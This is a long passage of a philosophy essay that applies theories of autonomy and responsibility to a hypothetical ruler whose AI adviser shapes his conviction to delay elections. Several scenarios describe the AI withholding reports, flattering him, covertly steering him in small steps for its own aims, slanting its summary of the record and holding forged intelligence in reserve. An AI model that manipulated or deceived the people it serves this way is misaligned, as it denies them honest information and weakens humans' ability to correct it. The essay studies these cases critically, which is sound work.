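Suppose a civil servant hands the ruler a complete record of the two years, including every conversation, the reports the AI had and did not pass on, how its developers trained it, and what it was trying to achieve. He reads it over several weeks, in different moods. On the 2009 test, the conviction remains his only if he can go on holding it without feeling that something outside him is holding him to it, and can fit it into the same life as his old promise to hold every election on time. He does not have to like what he reads.

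The record may contain news about the provinces as well as about the ruler. If he reads the missing reports and no longer expects a civil war, he may just have corrected a mistake. Christman left open in 1991 whether his model applies to beliefs, and the later version concerns values and commitments. The ruler might drop the forecast without being alienated from his commitment to putting lives before electoral deadlines. The decree would then lose its basis, even though the value behind it would pass Christman's test. As with Watson's account, the test has to cover the forecast too to be useful here.

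If the AI argued openly, the ruler learns little from the record. The transcripts contain his own objections and the AI's best case for holding the vote. He may regret giving up an old principle, but the conviction remains his if he still recognises what moved him as reasons and feels that he chose to give the principle up.

If the AI selected the evidence, the ruler finds a folder he has never seen, about elections that helped to end wars. He can be angry with the AI and still keep his conviction, but to pass the test he must read the folder and still judge that the danger in his own provinces justifies delaying elections. He must also not suspect that he is defending this view only because somebody put it in his mind. A ruler who thinks "I don't know what I would have believed" and wants to start again does not pass.

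The record of drift by flattery is embarrassing. The AI praised his judgement whenever he leaned towards delay, and also on the few evenings when he leaned the other way. But Christman's test concerns his attitude to the conviction, not his embarrassment about his vanity while it was forming. The conviction stays his if he can regard the original leaning as a serious judgement of his own and the praise as unnecessary. If he suspects that there was never much behind the leaning except the praise, the conviction may start to feel like a habit someone else gave him.

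If the AI steered the ruler covertly, he learns that it wanted the decree for its own purposes and planned the small steps that led him to it. He is then in the position of the kidnapped revolutionary. To keep the conviction as his own, he would have to think that his reasons for the decree differ from the AI's and are good enough on their own, and he would have to feel no urge to undo what it did to him. Some people could do this, but most would probably recoil from the conviction. If he would too, it was not his when he signed the decree.

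In the requested change case, the ruler remembers asking for the change. A footnote in *Autonomy and Personal History* supports a lenient verdict here. Christman argues that for any process that supposedly destroys autonomy, we can imagine a person who autonomously wants her choices to come about that way, and for her the process expresses self-government. Colburn reaches a similar result, also in a footnote. Someone who has failed to reform his character by open means might ask an expert in covert persuasion to change him, and his decision to use covert means would not itself be covert.

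Both arguments assume that the request was the ruler's own. But the record might show that the AI had been mentioning for weeks beforehand how well he would sleep without his doubts. He would then need to be able to accept the history of the request too.

### A reaction the adviser has shaped

Weimer (2009), in *Beyond History*, doubts that imagined reactions can settle the question. How the ruler would respond to the record depends on the mind he has now, which the AI has been influencing for two years. Suppose the AI also prepared him for discovering its covert steering by occasionally remarking that a wise leader judges advice by its quality, not by the adviser's motives. When he reads that it was steering him, he doesn't object. His conviction passes the 2009 test because the manipulation was so thorough, which is the same result that made a purely structural endorsement account hard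 to accept.

Weimer suspects that only a theory that refers directly to the past can distinguish two people with identical minds but different histories. That seems a little too strong. Two such rulers would read different records, and the same person can accept a record of open argument but recoil from a record of steering. Christman's test can therefore distinguish them unless the AI has also changed the ruler's capacity to recoil, in which case the objection succeeds.

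Christman knew of the danger. He had criticised a similar proposal by Robert Young because conditioning might be so strong that a victim would still identify with a desire even after learning its source. His best reply to Weimer is the fifth condition. In the chapter on liberal legitimacy, he writes that reflection does not count if distorting factors guarantee a particular result. His examples are drugs that prevent concentration, torture or intimidation that stops a person from considering alternatives, and an education that severely limits the chances to raise questions and reach independent conclusions. Two years with an adviser that discouraged awkward questions about advisers might resemble that education. If so, the ruler's indifference to the history is not evidence that the conviction is his, and under the fifth condition it is not.

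This answers the extreme case, in which the AI has made his acceptance certain. An adviser that only makes acceptance much more likely doesn't guarantee it, and many good teachers also make their pupils more likely to accept what they taught. We still need a way to tell which of these influences distort reflection and which improve it. If we do that by looking at how the ruler became someone who isn't troubled to learn where his conviction came from, then history matters directly, and Christman has conceded Weimer's main point.

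The alternative is to judge the shrug by a standard for how people ought to react, but Quante describes a dilemma in choosing one. If the imagined reflection uses the person's own psychological make-up as its standard, whatever has corrupted the make-up also corrupts the verdict. If it uses general assumptions about what is reasonable, the verdict no longer reflects this particular person and his life, which was the reason for consulting him.

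The 1991 version partly avoids this problem because the test is how the ruler would have reacted while the change was going on. In the first few months, he had not yet heard that motives don't matter, and he would have resisted. This version doesn't condemn every real change of mind, since he had to tolerate only the process. He could have disliked where an open argument was taking him and still have let it continue. The test becomes less reliable over time, because by the twentieth month the AI has already influenced the man whose resistance is supposed to count. The fairest person to consult is therefore the ruler near the beginning, shown the whole plan. The 1991 version is probably the better test for an adult who had a settled outlook before the influence started, while the newer version suits upbringing, where there was no earlier outlook to consult.

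Whichever version is right about ownership, the ruler's reaction to the record affects how easily humans can correct his regime. If he would be repelled by how his conviction was formed, he fails the 2009 test, but telling him the truth might be enough to get the decree withdrawn, so in one sense humans could still change course. If he wouldn't mind, he passes the test, and telling him the truth achieves nothing. So if an AI covertly steered two such rulers to their convictions, the regime would be harder to correct under the one whose conviction counts as his own.

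### Depending on the AI for the record

Christman's test is hypothetical, so the ruler's conviction can pass or fail it even if nobody ever assembles a record of how it was formed. But anyone who wants to apply the test needs that record, and the ruler may have to get it from the AI. Two years of daily conversation would run to thousands of pages, and a busy ruler would naturally ask the AI to summarise them.

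An AI that selected the ruler's evidence can also select which episodes to include in the summary of how he formed his conviction. An AI that learned to please him may tell him that he weighed its advice independently. If it had an aim of its own, it has a strong motive to leave that out. He can rely on the summary if the AI persuaded him through open argument, but that is also when he needs it least.

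Getting the raw transcripts from another source would help, but they might still not be an adequate description. They would show what the AI told him, including its compliments, but not what it left out or the training that produced the compliments. In covert steering, each remark might look like ordinary advice, and the transcripts would not show the purpose that connects the remarks.

Even with an honest and complete record, the ruler would not be an impartial reader. Christman himself reviews psychological research showing that people understand themselves poorly. People accept claims that fit their picture of themselves and resist those that disturb it, whatever the evidence. They find flaws in unflattering evidence and search their memories selectively for signs of traits they would like to have. They take credit for successes and blame circumstances for failures. They also regularly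 misidentify the causes of their own behaviour. A ruler who thinks of himself as nobody's puppet has a strong motive to find mistakes in a document suggesting he was one.

Christman accepts these findings but denies that they damage his test, which takes the person's point of view as it is and does not require accurate self-knowledge. He supports this by distinguishing two reasons for letting people speak for themselves. The first is that they know their own values best, which the research makes doubtful. The second is that citizens in a democracy should put forward values they are prepared to adopt and stand behind, whether or not they are experts on their own minds. This second reason is a good one for respecting a voter's account of what he believes, but a weaker one for taking the ruler's word, because the ruler has just acted on his conviction to deprive the voters of their say.

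A reviewer of Christman's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that the test is hypothetical, so someone who has never examined his life would count as fully autonomous as long as he would not be alienated from it if he did. The reviewer thinks autonomy requires some actual reflection, and that without it there is little reason to treat a person as the authority on his own values. This objection is persuasive for a ruler who never wonders why he changed his mind about elections. But requiring him to reflect will not help much if he does so using the AI's summary of his history. He would find that history satisfactory, and would be harder to convince otherwise than someone who had never examined it.

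Quante proposes treating people as autonomous by default and withdrawing that presumption only when someone gives a specific, well-founded reason for doubt. This protects the ruler from rivals who merely dislike his adviser, but it also requires someone to be in a position to raise the doubt. A minister with her own copies of the transcripts and of the reports that went into the system might notice that half the reports never reached the ruler. If the AI keeps the only copies, the presumption will stand in all five cases.

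## Histories that make a conviction not one's own

An adviser that has spent two years shaping the ruler's mind may also have shaped how he would react to learning about it. Alfred Mele's theory avoids this difficulty because it doesn't depend on the ruler's reaction. Mele holds that the way a person actually acquired a conviction can make it not their own, even if learning about it wouldn't trouble them.

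### Two philosophers with the same mind

Mele argues from psychological twins, people whose minds are alike but came to be that way differently. Cyr retells Mele's best-known example in *Why History Matters for Moral Responsibility*. Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and enjoys almost all of it. Her colleague Beth is just as talented but values many things above philosophy, for reasons she has examined and refined over many years. Their dean wants Beth to be like Ann. Without telling either woman, he hires psychologists to find out what makes Ann so productive, and they conclude that it is how she ranks her values. A team of brainwashers then gives Beth the same ranking and erases every value that competes with it. Beth now stays at the office into the evening to review a manuscript, which she would never have done before.

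Most readers feel that Ann governs herself and Beth does not. A purely structural account cannot support different judgments about them, so Mele concludes that history must matter. Frankfurt denies this and accepts the same judgment about both.

Some philosophers have looked instead for a hidden present difference between the victim and her twin. Weimer discusses David Shoemaker's suggestion that the victim cannot reflect critically on her implanted values and so lacks an ability her twin has. Weimer answers that the manipulator need not disable any ability. He can make the new values central to the victim's identity, so that she uses them to judge the rest of her life and seldom judges the values themselves. Ann presumably treats her own deepest values much the same way.

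Like Ann and Beth, the five versions of the ruler are nearly psychological twins, so Ann and Beth's story gives a reason to expect different verdicts on them. The story does not show which features of a history make a conviction not one's own, so Mele needed exact conditions to identify them.

### Compelled attitudes

In *Autonomous Agents* (1995), Mele holds that nobody autonomously possesses a "pro-attitude" (such as a desire, value or preference) that is compelled. As Weimer sets out the theory, a pro-attitude is compelled if it meets four conditions.

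1. The person came to have it in a way that bypassed his capacities for control over his mental life.
2. Because of the bypassing, he is practically unable to shed it.
3. He did not arrange or carry out the bypassing himself.
4. He has no other attitudes, and had none earlier, that would support his identifying with it. Supporting attitudes do not count if they too are unsheddable products of bypassing that he did not ask for.

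The capacities in the first clause include rationally assessing and revising one's values, and identifying with values after informed, critical reflection. An influence bypasses these capacities if it changes an attitude without engaging them. De Marco (2022), in *Manipulation, machine induction, and bypassing*, points out that bypassing cannot be enough on its own to disqualify the attitude, because many everyday influences probably bypass these capacities.

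A person is practically unable to shed an attitude if his own psychology keeps him from bringing about the conditions in which he could drop it, and nothing else is going to bring them about. Mele's character Mabel, described in Cyr's *Review of Alfred Mele’s Manipulated Agents*, shows why this inability matters for responsibility. She can instantly undo any change that a manipulator makes to her mind, so if she keeps an implanted value, it is plausible to hold her responsible for acting on it.

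The last clause exempts attitudes that suit the person anyway. If a hypnotist gives a love of hill walking to someone who already loves mountains and exercise, she has reasons of her own to welcome it. The exception about supporting attitudes removes this exemption when the manipulator also implanted the reasons for welcoming the attitude, as the brainwashers did when they gave Beth a complete ranking of values.

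If the AI persuaded the ruler by open argument, his conviction is not compelled, because the AI engaged his mental capacities instead of bypassing them. This is true even if he can no longer give up the conviction.

A conviction formed from evidence the AI selected is harder to judge. The ruler assessed what he read and revised his view accordingly, so he used his reason throughout. But Mele's list requires informed reflection, and the AI made sure that the ruler's reflection was uninformed. Whether he can shed the conviction depends partly on the people around him. He can if a minister is likely to bring him the missing reports, but he may be unable to if the AI controls everything he reads, even though his mind is the same in both cases.

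Drift by flattery involves bypassing to the extent that praise replaced evidence, even though nobody intended the result. De Marco and Cyr's *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1* describes Natalie, a gentle woman whose values change overnight because of a strange electromagnetic storm, and who then kills her neighbour. If she is not responsible for the killing, it cannot be because somebody manipulated her. Still, the flattered ruler probably does not meet Mele's conditions, because he leaned towards delay before the praise began and that leaning supports the conviction.

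Covert steering may not count as compulsion, for a similar reason. Suppose again that the ruler has always valued peace above procedure. That value would support his identifying with the decree, so on Mele's account the conviction is not compelled, even if the AI bypassed his judgement and he can't shed the conviction. A skilled manipulator would prefer to work this way, because conclusions that suit the victim's existing values are the easiest to install. Mele's exemption therefore seems too generous here, since a value that could have led the ruler to a conviction need not be the reason he reached it.

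If the ruler asked the AI to remove his doubts, and he was not compelled to want this, that history does not make his conviction any less his own, because he arranged the change himself.

Even if a conviction doesn't meet Mele's conditions, it may not be the ruler's own, because those conditions describe one way of failing to possess an attitude autonomously, and there may be others.

### A sudden reversal of values

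In *Manipulated Agents* (2019), Mele turned from autonomy to moral responsibility and dropped the idea of unsheddable values because it had confused his readers. His central character is now Sally, one of the kindest people on Earth. She was petty and somewhat cruel as a teenager, but she worked hard on her character until seriously hurting anyone was out of the question for her. One night psychologists erase her values and implant a killer's. She wakes with a surprising desire to kill an unpleasant neighbour, finds that it fits her values, and acts on it that afternoon. The psychologists reverse the changes the next night. Mele judges that Sally is not morally responsible for the killing, and Cyr notes that most participants in experiments with similar stories seem to agree.

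Mele drew a principle with four clauses from such stories, and restates it in *Moral Responsibility* (2025). A person does not do something freely, and is not morally responsible for doing it, if all of the following hold:

1. For years, until manipulators got to him, his values ruled out his even acquiring a desire to do that kind of thing.
2. He was morally responsible for having those long-standing values.
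3. Some very recent manipulation suddenly and radically transformed his values, which made the action attractive to him. He had not agreed to this manipulation and bears no moral responsibility for it.
4. The transformation ensures one of two results. Either he can still intentionally do otherwise, but only because of values that the manipulation produced and that are radically unlike the ones it erased, or his new values leave him with at least a "Luther-style" inability to do otherwise.

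The phrase "Luther-style inability" refers to Martin Luther's supposed declaration that he could do no other. As the philosopher Daniel Dennett reads it, Luther could not do otherwise because he saw the situation so clearly, and nothing was wrong with his self-control.

None of the ruler's five histories meets all four clauses. Open argument does not bypass his judgement, and he consented to the requested change. When the AI selects the evidence, flatters him or steers him covertly, the change takes two years, so it is not sudden and most of it is not very recent. The clauses may also fail to apply for other reasons. He may sometimes have wanted to postpone an election even when he believed firmly in holding them on time, and enough of his old attachment to voting may survive to help him refuse to sign.

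But the principle gives only a sufficient condition for lacking responsibility, so the ruler might not be responsible even if it doesn't apply. Mele gives the example of Mike, a little rascal whose values manipulators replace overnight with those of a kind boy. The next morning, Mike does something nice for a playmate. The principle doesn't apply to him because a small child has no long-standing values for which he is responsible. Mele is still strongly disinclined to count him as responsible for the good deed. The manipulators implanted the new values without Mike's consent, those values are far from his old ones, and he had no chance of doing the deed without the manipulation.

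The covertly steered ruler resembles Mike in all these respects. A ruler persuaded by open argument may also resemble Mike in one of them, since without the AI he might never have changed his mind. So the objection to covert steering has to be that the AI instilled the conviction without letting the ruler judge it, not merely that he wouldn't hold it without the AI.

Settling whether the ruler is responsible would not settle whether he is autonomous either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on personal autonomy suggests that someone who cannot appreciate the difference between right and wrong might govern herself yet not be to blame for doing wrong. According to De Marco and Cyr, John Martin Fischer thinks that a person can also be responsible without being autonomous, and that people's reactions to victims like Sally reflect a loss of autonomy. If he is right, Mele's stories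 are better evidence about whether the ruler governs himself than about whether he deserves blame.

Philosophers disagree sharply about how much Sally is to blame. *Quality of will and radical value reversals* (2020) argues that a reversal like hers may reduce a person's blameworthiness but does not remove it. *Implanted Desires, Self-Formation, and Blame* goes further and treats how people acquire their values as largely irrelevant to responsibility. Manuel Vargas, whom Cyr quotes, imagines Beth with evil values for a single day and holds her responsible for what she does that day, because "boy, did she act with ill will". Someone could accept any of these views and still think that Sally did not govern herself that afternoon.

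### People without a past

Mele requires only that a person's history lack certain things. On his view, people need not have shaped their own values, or even have a past. His reason is that there could be "instant agents", imaginary beings such as Athena, who comes into existence by magic with beliefs, desires and values, and can shed any of them at will. If such a being is possible, she might possess her values autonomously and be responsible for acting on them in her first moment. A theory that required earlier actions would rule this out.

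Mele is not sure that Athena is possible. On Donald Davidson's view of the mind, a being that came about in this way would have no thoughts yet. Mele therefore adds the case of "minutelings". Technicians grow a cloned human body, keep it unconscious for years, and then merge it with the complete psychological profile of a real person, including copies of that person's memories. The minuteling wakes, faces a moral decision, and dies within a minute. Mele does not know whether it would be responsible for that decision, and he leaves the question open because he can refute Frankfurt without answering it.

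Fischer and Mark Ravizza do require a certain history, in which people came to see themselves as agents, and as fair targets for praise and blame, in an appropriate way and on the basis of evidence. Mele tests this with Phil, a kind man who believes on philosophical grounds that nobody deserves praise or blame. Surgeons implant the opposite belief overnight, and the next morning Phil helps build a house for charity, as he often does at weekends. Few people would deny him credit just because surgeons gave him the belief. But Phil would have helped build the house anyway, whereas the ruler would not have signed the decree without his new conviction.

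McKenna (2021), in *On Manipulated Agents and History-Sensitive Compatibilism*, proposes as a compromise the minimal requirement that a person have a history and that certain things be absent from it. For a ruler with fifty years of history, this should give much the same verdict as Mele's view. If autonomy needs only the absence of a bad history, critics have to find the fault, so missing transcripts help the ruler. A stronger requirement, that he helped form the conviction himself, would shift the burden of proof to his defenders, and missing transcripts would then count against him.

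### Sixty small steps

Small steps can add up to a reversal as complete as Sally's. Suppose, for illustration, that each of 60 conversations moves the ruler 5% of the remaining distance from his starting view to the AI's target. His starting view has a weight of 0.95 after one conversation and 0.95ⁿ after *n* conversations, and the target has the rest. He passes the halfway point in the fourteenth conversation, and after the sixtieth his starting view has a weight of 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%.

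The first conversation moves him the furthest, 5% of the line, and the last moves him about 0.25% of it. If he talks to the AI every day for two years, it needs to steer him in only about one conversation in twelve. This assumes that nothing pulls him back. If his ministers and his own memory moved him 5% of the way back towards his starting view after each conversation, he would end up about halfway along the line and stay there.

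The same arithmetic applies to an honest and patient teacher, so it cannot show that anything has gone wrong. It does mean that a principle limited to sudden changes will miss some very large gradual ones.

In a similar case from De Marco, a manipulator gives a man called Plum many small nudges throughout his life, until Plum decides to kill someone. No single nudge reverses his values or leaves him with an attitude he cannot shed, and he keeps control of what he does. De Marco is unsure what people will think of Plum. His life can be described equally accurately as a series of nudges that ended in a killing or as a series of choices that he controlled. Advertisers and political campaigns already influence people in a similar way.

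The description in terms of controlled choices is less reassuring in the ruler's case. He could have resisted any single remark, but he would have needed a reason to, and the AI kept each step small so that he would have none. De Marco allows that Plum's case would be significantly different if Plum had no opportunity to shed the new attitudes, learn to resist them or fit them into his other values.

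One could try to repair Mele's 2019 principle by deleting "suddenly" and "very recent". Most ordinary education would still fall outside the principle, even though education also transforms people's values over many years. Young children have no long-standing values for which they are responsible, so their upbringing does not meet the second clause. An adult who changes her mind through reading and argument uses her capacities for control, so nobody has bypassed them.

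The repair has trouble with adults who change slowly without noticing. A man who emigrates at thirty might, by fifty, have absorbed attitudes to family and religion that he would once have found unthinkable. He picked them up mostly by imitation. Nobody persuaded him, and he never agreed to the change. Without the time limits he might meet every clause, yet it seems harsh to conclude that he does not govern himself when he acts on these attitudes.

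Time probably matters because people can use it to respond to a change in their values. Mele continues Beth's story in a later paper that Cyr describes. After a year of hard philosophical work, Beth has reflected on her implanted values and embraced them because they support what she always valued most, and she is now responsible for acting on them. So a better principle might replace suddenness with the lack of a real opportunity to assess the change, resist it or fit it in with one's other values. The emigrant had twenty years of letters from home and arguments with his children, and nobody was trying to keep him from noticing the change. The ruler had two years, but the AI made sure there was nothing for him to notice on any single evening.

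This version would cover covert steering without treating education as manipulation. It would also cover evidence selected by the AI, if the AI controlled most of what the ruler read. It is less precise than Mele's because someone has to judge whether an opportunity was real, which depends on what the ruler could still recognise as a reason to stop and think.

The conviction may also have stopped being the ruler's own gradually rather than in one particular conversation. Mele describes a man named Carl who has resolved to give up snacks for six months and who gives in to an urge about one day in ten. If a manipulator uses a subliminal message to cause one more urge of the usual strength, and Carl eats a snack, he is plausibly as responsible as on any other day he gives in. Cyr imagines a series of cases that starts with Carl and ends with manipulation as thorough as Beth's, and objects that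 Mele may have to say that full responsibility suddenly becomes none somewhere in the series. Cyr prefers to say that responsibility decreases as the influence grows. De Marco thinks that a theory based on bypassing can also allow for degrees. If the same is true of autonomy, each instance of covert steering made the conviction a little less the ruler's own.

### Agreeing in advance

If the ruler requests the change, the AI may transform him as quickly as the psychologists transformed Sally, but both of Mele's sets of conditions exempt him because he asked for it. Another of Mele's examples, which Weimer examines in detail, suggests that this exemption cannot last for ever.

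Mele considers Alice, an addiction specialist who decides, after careful reflection, to become a heroin addict so that she can experience certain effects directly. She deliberately develops an irresistible desire for the drug. Later she becomes convinced that the experiment is more dangerous than she had realised and judges it best to get rid of the desire immediately, but she can't. Mele concludes that she developed the desire autonomously but no longer possesses it autonomously.

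In his 1993 article, Mele concluded from this that a person possesses a desire autonomously during some period only if he can shed it then or does not rationally judge that shedding it would be best. He left this condition out of his 1995 theory. Weimer points out that the later theory therefore gives no grounds for calling Alice's craving non-autonomous, because she arranged it herself.

A theory that counted attitudes as a person's own only if the person could shed them would be too strict. Luther could not have given up his convictions when he faced the assembly at Worms, and a devoted father cannot stop caring about his children, but these values may be entirely their own. Weimer thinks that Mele's 1993 condition is too lenient. He imagines a second researcher who has also made herself an addict. She meets the condition because she has exceptional willpower and access to treatment, so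 she could give up heroin if she judged it best. But the addiction keeps her from ever asking whether she should, and if she tried to think about it, she would lose concentration or irrationally conclude that everything was under control.

The ruler without doubts is more like this second researcher than like Alice. He isn't struggling against his conviction, and he will never rationally judge it best to give it up if the AI has removed whatever would have led him to question it.

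Richard Arneson proposes a condition that addresses this part of the problem. In his view, an autonomous person chooses a plan of life through critical reflection and stays disposed to review it if disturbing or unexpected evidence shows the need. The person decides for himself how much evidence should trigger a review, but must also be ready to reconsider that decision if surprising evidence calls it into question.

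Weimer objects to letting people set their own trigger. Suppose Alice decides to reconsider her addiction only if her husband asks her to. New evidence that the experiment is dangerous has no bearing on her husband's judgement, but it is obviously a reason to reconsider the addiction. Weimer therefore combines Arneson's idea with Mele's and drops the personal trigger. He holds that an attitude is autonomous only if the person is disposed and able to review it rationally when disturbing or unexpected evidence makes this necessary, and able to shed it if she then rationally judges that this would be best. Meeting these conditions is not sufficient for autonomy, because a brainwashed person might meet them.

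Whether the ruler satisfies the three conditions depends on how the AI removed his doubts. If it calmed the fear that kept him awake without impairing his judgement, he can still reopen the question when the militias disarm, and he satisfies all three. If it left him unable to take contrary evidence seriously, he can still satisfy Mele's 1993 condition, but he fails Arneson's and Weimer's. On Weimer's view he fails from the first night, even if no contrary evidence ever arrives, because he must always be able to review his conviction.

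Someone who has already considered the evidence can look the same from outside as someone who refuses to consider it. Weimer allows people to dismiss evidence without a thought if they have already taken it into account. After open argument, the ruler may throw away a newspaper column that repeats the best case for voting, because he has already heard and answered that case. But if the AI selected his evidence, the column may contain something new to him, and if he ignores it, his conviction may no longer be autonomous, even if it was before.

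The ruler might try to protect himself in Arneson's way by telling the AI to raise the subject again if the provinces stay quiet for three months. That could work if the AI is reliable. But if he learns that an election would end the AI's access to the state's computers, he has to be able to reconsider relying on it for the reminder. Alice would have the same reason to reconsider relying on her husband if she learned that he had become addicted too.

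Prior consent can still authorise much of this. For example, the ruler may decide he has thought about the question long enough and ask for help to stop worrying about it. His consent also makes him answerable for what follows. Mele accepts that a drunk driver can be responsible for killing a pedestrian because he was responsible for getting drunk. Similarly, a ruler who asked for certainty may be to blame for what he does once he has it, even if he can no longer think clearly about the question.

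But he consented on the evidence he had that night, and that consent cannot replace a judgement about evidence he had not seen. If the violence ends in the spring and he cannot ask whether the decree should end too, he no longer governs himself in this matter. His request still explains why he is certain, but it now binds him and he cannot revoke it. He could have asked for something safer, such as a change that wears off after a month or one that a named minister can reverse. Without such an arrangement, a human still chose the certainty and signed the decree, but only someone else can change course.

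## Can the ruler still respond to reasons?

On reasons-responsive accounts of autonomy, a person governs himself when he can recognise the reasons that bear on a decision and act on them. If the violence ends and the ruler cannot ask whether his decree should end too, he has lost that ability. These accounts give less weight to whether he endorses his conviction or could accept how he came by it.

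*The Right to One's Own Reasons* (Graff 2025) uses a visit to the dentist to distinguish two kinds of reason. A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of doing something, such as the fact that the dentist can cure a toothache. A motivating reason is the consideration that moves a person to act. If the dentist bribed her way through dental school and cannot treat anyone, the patient who trusts her has a motivating reason to go but no normative one. Graff holds that an autonomous person must be able to act for motivating reasons that are also normative reasons. The ruler signs because he expects a civil war. If no war is coming, he, like the patient, has a motivating reason but no normative one. He does not lose his autonomy through one such mistake, because Graff requires only that people be able to act for reasons of both kinds and succeed often enough.

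Knutzen (2020), in *The Trouble with Formal Views of Autonomy*, calls accounts like Frankfurt's and Christman's formal because they base autonomy on how a person's attitudes fit together or came about, and not on whether he can detect genuine reasons. Knutzen compares someone who meets the formal conditions but cannot detect genuine reasons to a blindfolded person throwing darts.

### Guidance control

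John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza developed the best-known account of reasons-responsiveness in a 1998 book, one chapter of which is online as *Moral Responsibility for Actions* (2012). They hold that moral responsibility requires a kind of control they call guidance control. A person has it when his action comes from his own, moderately reasons-responsive mechanism.

*Precis of My Way* (Fischer, 2010) describes a driver who turns right, not knowing that a fault in the steering would have sent the car right whichever way he turned the wheel. He guides the car, although he could not have made it go left. Fischer thinks that responsibility requires only this guidance. Suppose that the AI argued openly with the ruler but had forged intelligence reports ready in case he decided to hold the vote. He decided against it, so the AI never used them. On Fischer's view, he is as responsible for the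 decree as if the forgeries had never existed. But if the forgeries would certainly have worked, humans could not have changed the regime's course, and in that sense it was not human-controlled.

Fischer uses "mechanism" to mean roughly the way a person came to act. To test a mechanism, one holds it fixed, changes the reasons, and asks what the person would do. *Revising Reasons Reactivity* (2014) divides moderate responsiveness into regular receptivity and weak reactivity. Receptivity is the ability to recognise reasons, and it must follow an understandable pattern that includes some moral reasons. Reactivity is the ability to act on those reasons. It can be much weaker, because there need be only one possible situation in which the person, deciding in the same way, would act on a sufficient reason to do otherwise.

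Mele objected that weak reactivity is too easy to satisfy. A ruler might read the casualty figures and the court rulings, agree that they count heavily against his decree, and still be willing to lift it only if a crowd set fire to the palace. He recognises reasons well and would act on one of them, so he meets the condition. Fischer has defended the condition by arguing that reactivity is "all of a piece", so that someone who can act on one good reason can act on others. He admits that many philosophers are unconvinced, and says he could give up this claim and keep the rest of his theory.

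Another objection applies more directly to the ruler. Someone may be able to recognise reasons in general but not the particular reason that counted against what he did. He would seem to have guidance control, but it is doubtful that he is to blame. A ruler whose adviser has hidden one crucial folder is in this position.

Guidance control requires a mechanism that is the person's own as well as responsive to reasons, because a secret manipulator could install a responsive mechanism. Fischer mentions *The Manchurian Candidate*, in which a victim of secret mind control reasons with a mechanism that is not his own. People make a mechanism their own by taking responsibility for it, which means coming to see themselves, based on evidence, as agents and as fair targets for praise and blame.

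This is a theory of responsibility, and Fischer thinks a person can be responsible without being autonomous. Knutzen agrees, but argues that an autonomous person must be responsible. If Knutzen is right, a ruler who fails Fischer and Ravizza's test for guidance control is not autonomous in this matter, but a ruler who passes it may still lack autonomy.

### The ruler's mind, or his mind and the AI

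The test requires us to hold fixed the way the ruler decided, but he decided by talking to an AI adviser. We can hold fixed only his own reasoning, or the whole process, including what the AI tends to report and leave out. In *Guidance control and the anti-akrasia chip*, Ovenden discusses a chip to counter akrasia, or acting against one's own better judgement, and states the responsiveness condition in terms of the process that leads to an action. That wording doesn't require the process to take place entirely in a person's head.

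The choice between assessing the ruler's own reasoning and assessing the whole process that formed his convictions matters most when the AI selects the evidence. If the AI had shown him the reports about elections that ended wars, he might well have changed his mind, so his own reasoning responds to reasons. But if the facts had been different and the AI had kept selecting evidence in the same way, he would have signed the same decree, so the process as a whole does not respond to reasons.

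Fischer relies on intuitions about clear cases of the same mechanism, and the ruler's case is not clear. Suppose a judge reads only the papers her clerk passes on, and the clerk has thrown away evidence of an alibi. Nobody would fault her reasoning, and she may deserve no blame for convicting an innocent man. But to judge whether that court can tell the innocent from the guilty, we have to include the clerk. Similarly, the ruler's own mind is probably the right unit for deciding how far to blame him, and the larger process that includes the AI is the right one for explaining what determines his decrees.

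Judging responsiveness by the larger unit implies that a bad press could make a whole population unresponsive to reasons, since everybody depends on newspapers and colleagues. This is awkward, but it has some plausibility, because people who live under heavy censorship are worse placed to govern their own lives. If the ruler hears from his generals, reads the papers and visits the provinces, the AI is one source among several, and he combines them himself. The more of his information passes through the AI, the stronger the case for treating it as part of the way he decides.

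Covert steering also makes ownership harder to judge. The ruler takes responsibility for relying on an adviser he believes to be honest. But the adviser he actually relies on has its own aims for him, and it is doubtful that he has taken responsibility for relying on such an adviser.

### JoJo and the ability to see what is right

Susan Wolf contributed a case to this debate that involves a ruler but no AI. JoJo is the favourite son of Jo the First, the sadistic dictator of a small country. He spends his childhood at his father's side, takes him as a model, and as an adult sends people to prison, torture or death on a whim. Nobody forces him to do this, and when he asks himself whether he wants to be this sort of person, he wholeheartedly answers yes.

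JoJo meets both Frankfurt's and Watson's conditions. In *Sanity and the Metaphysics of Responsibility* (Wolf 1987), Wolf nevertheless doubts that he is responsible for his actions, because someone with that childhood could hardly have turned out otherwise. Nobody creates their own deepest self, so Wolf does not make this a condition of responsibility. She requires sanity instead, a condition borrowed from criminal law. A responsible person must be able to govern his actions by his desires and his desires by his deep self, and the deep self must be sane, meaning that he can tell right from wrong and appreciate the world for what it is. Wolf thinks that many slaveholders and Nazis were not fully responsible either, since their societies had given them mistaken values that they could not help having.

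Wolf expected readers to share the verdict on JoJo. In *Insanity, Deep Selves, and Moral Responsibility*, Faraci and Shoemaker (2010) tested this by giving three groups of 30 students different versions of the story and asking them to rate how blameworthy JoJo was from 1 to 7. The average rating was 5.8 when the story left out his upbringing. It fell to 4.77, still above "somewhat blameworthy", when the story included his upbringing in a country cut off from the outside world. In the third version, JoJo also spent a year abroad and saw leaders treat their subjects with respect. Faraci and Shoemaker had expected this to increase the blame, but the average was 4.93, not significantly different from the version without the trip.

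The samples were small, and judgments about blame do not settle whether someone governs himself. But Faraci and Shoemaker also point out that JoJo's failure to see the wrong in torture does not prove that he cannot see it. He may be ignorant, and information can correct ignorance but not an incapacity. Likewise, an advised ruler who has forgotten what voters lose when an election is cancelled may only need to meet some of them to understand it again.

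The usual objection to Wolf's condition is that it makes autonomy depend on having good values. Knutzen answers by separating two kinds of constraint. A theory could require Adam and Eve to leave the fruit alone in order to be autonomous, which restricts what they may choose. Or it could require them to be able to appreciate the reasons for leaving it alone, in which case they can still eat it autonomously. Wolf's condition is of the second kind. A ruler who understands what elections are for, weighs that against the danger of war and reaches the wrong answer has still acted autonomously, so the decree alone does not prove that he cannot respond to reasons.

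This answer is good but incomplete, because it leaves open which reasons are genuine. Faraci and Shoemaker think that Wolf's condition depends on moral facts that sane people perceive much as they perceive physical objects, and many philosophers deny that such facts exist. Graff stays neutral on whether normative reasons hold whatever a person wants, as Derek Parfit thought, or depend on what he would want after deliberating rationally, as Bernard Williams thought. This neutrality has a drawback, because on Williams's view a consistent JoJo might be responding well to all the reasons he has.

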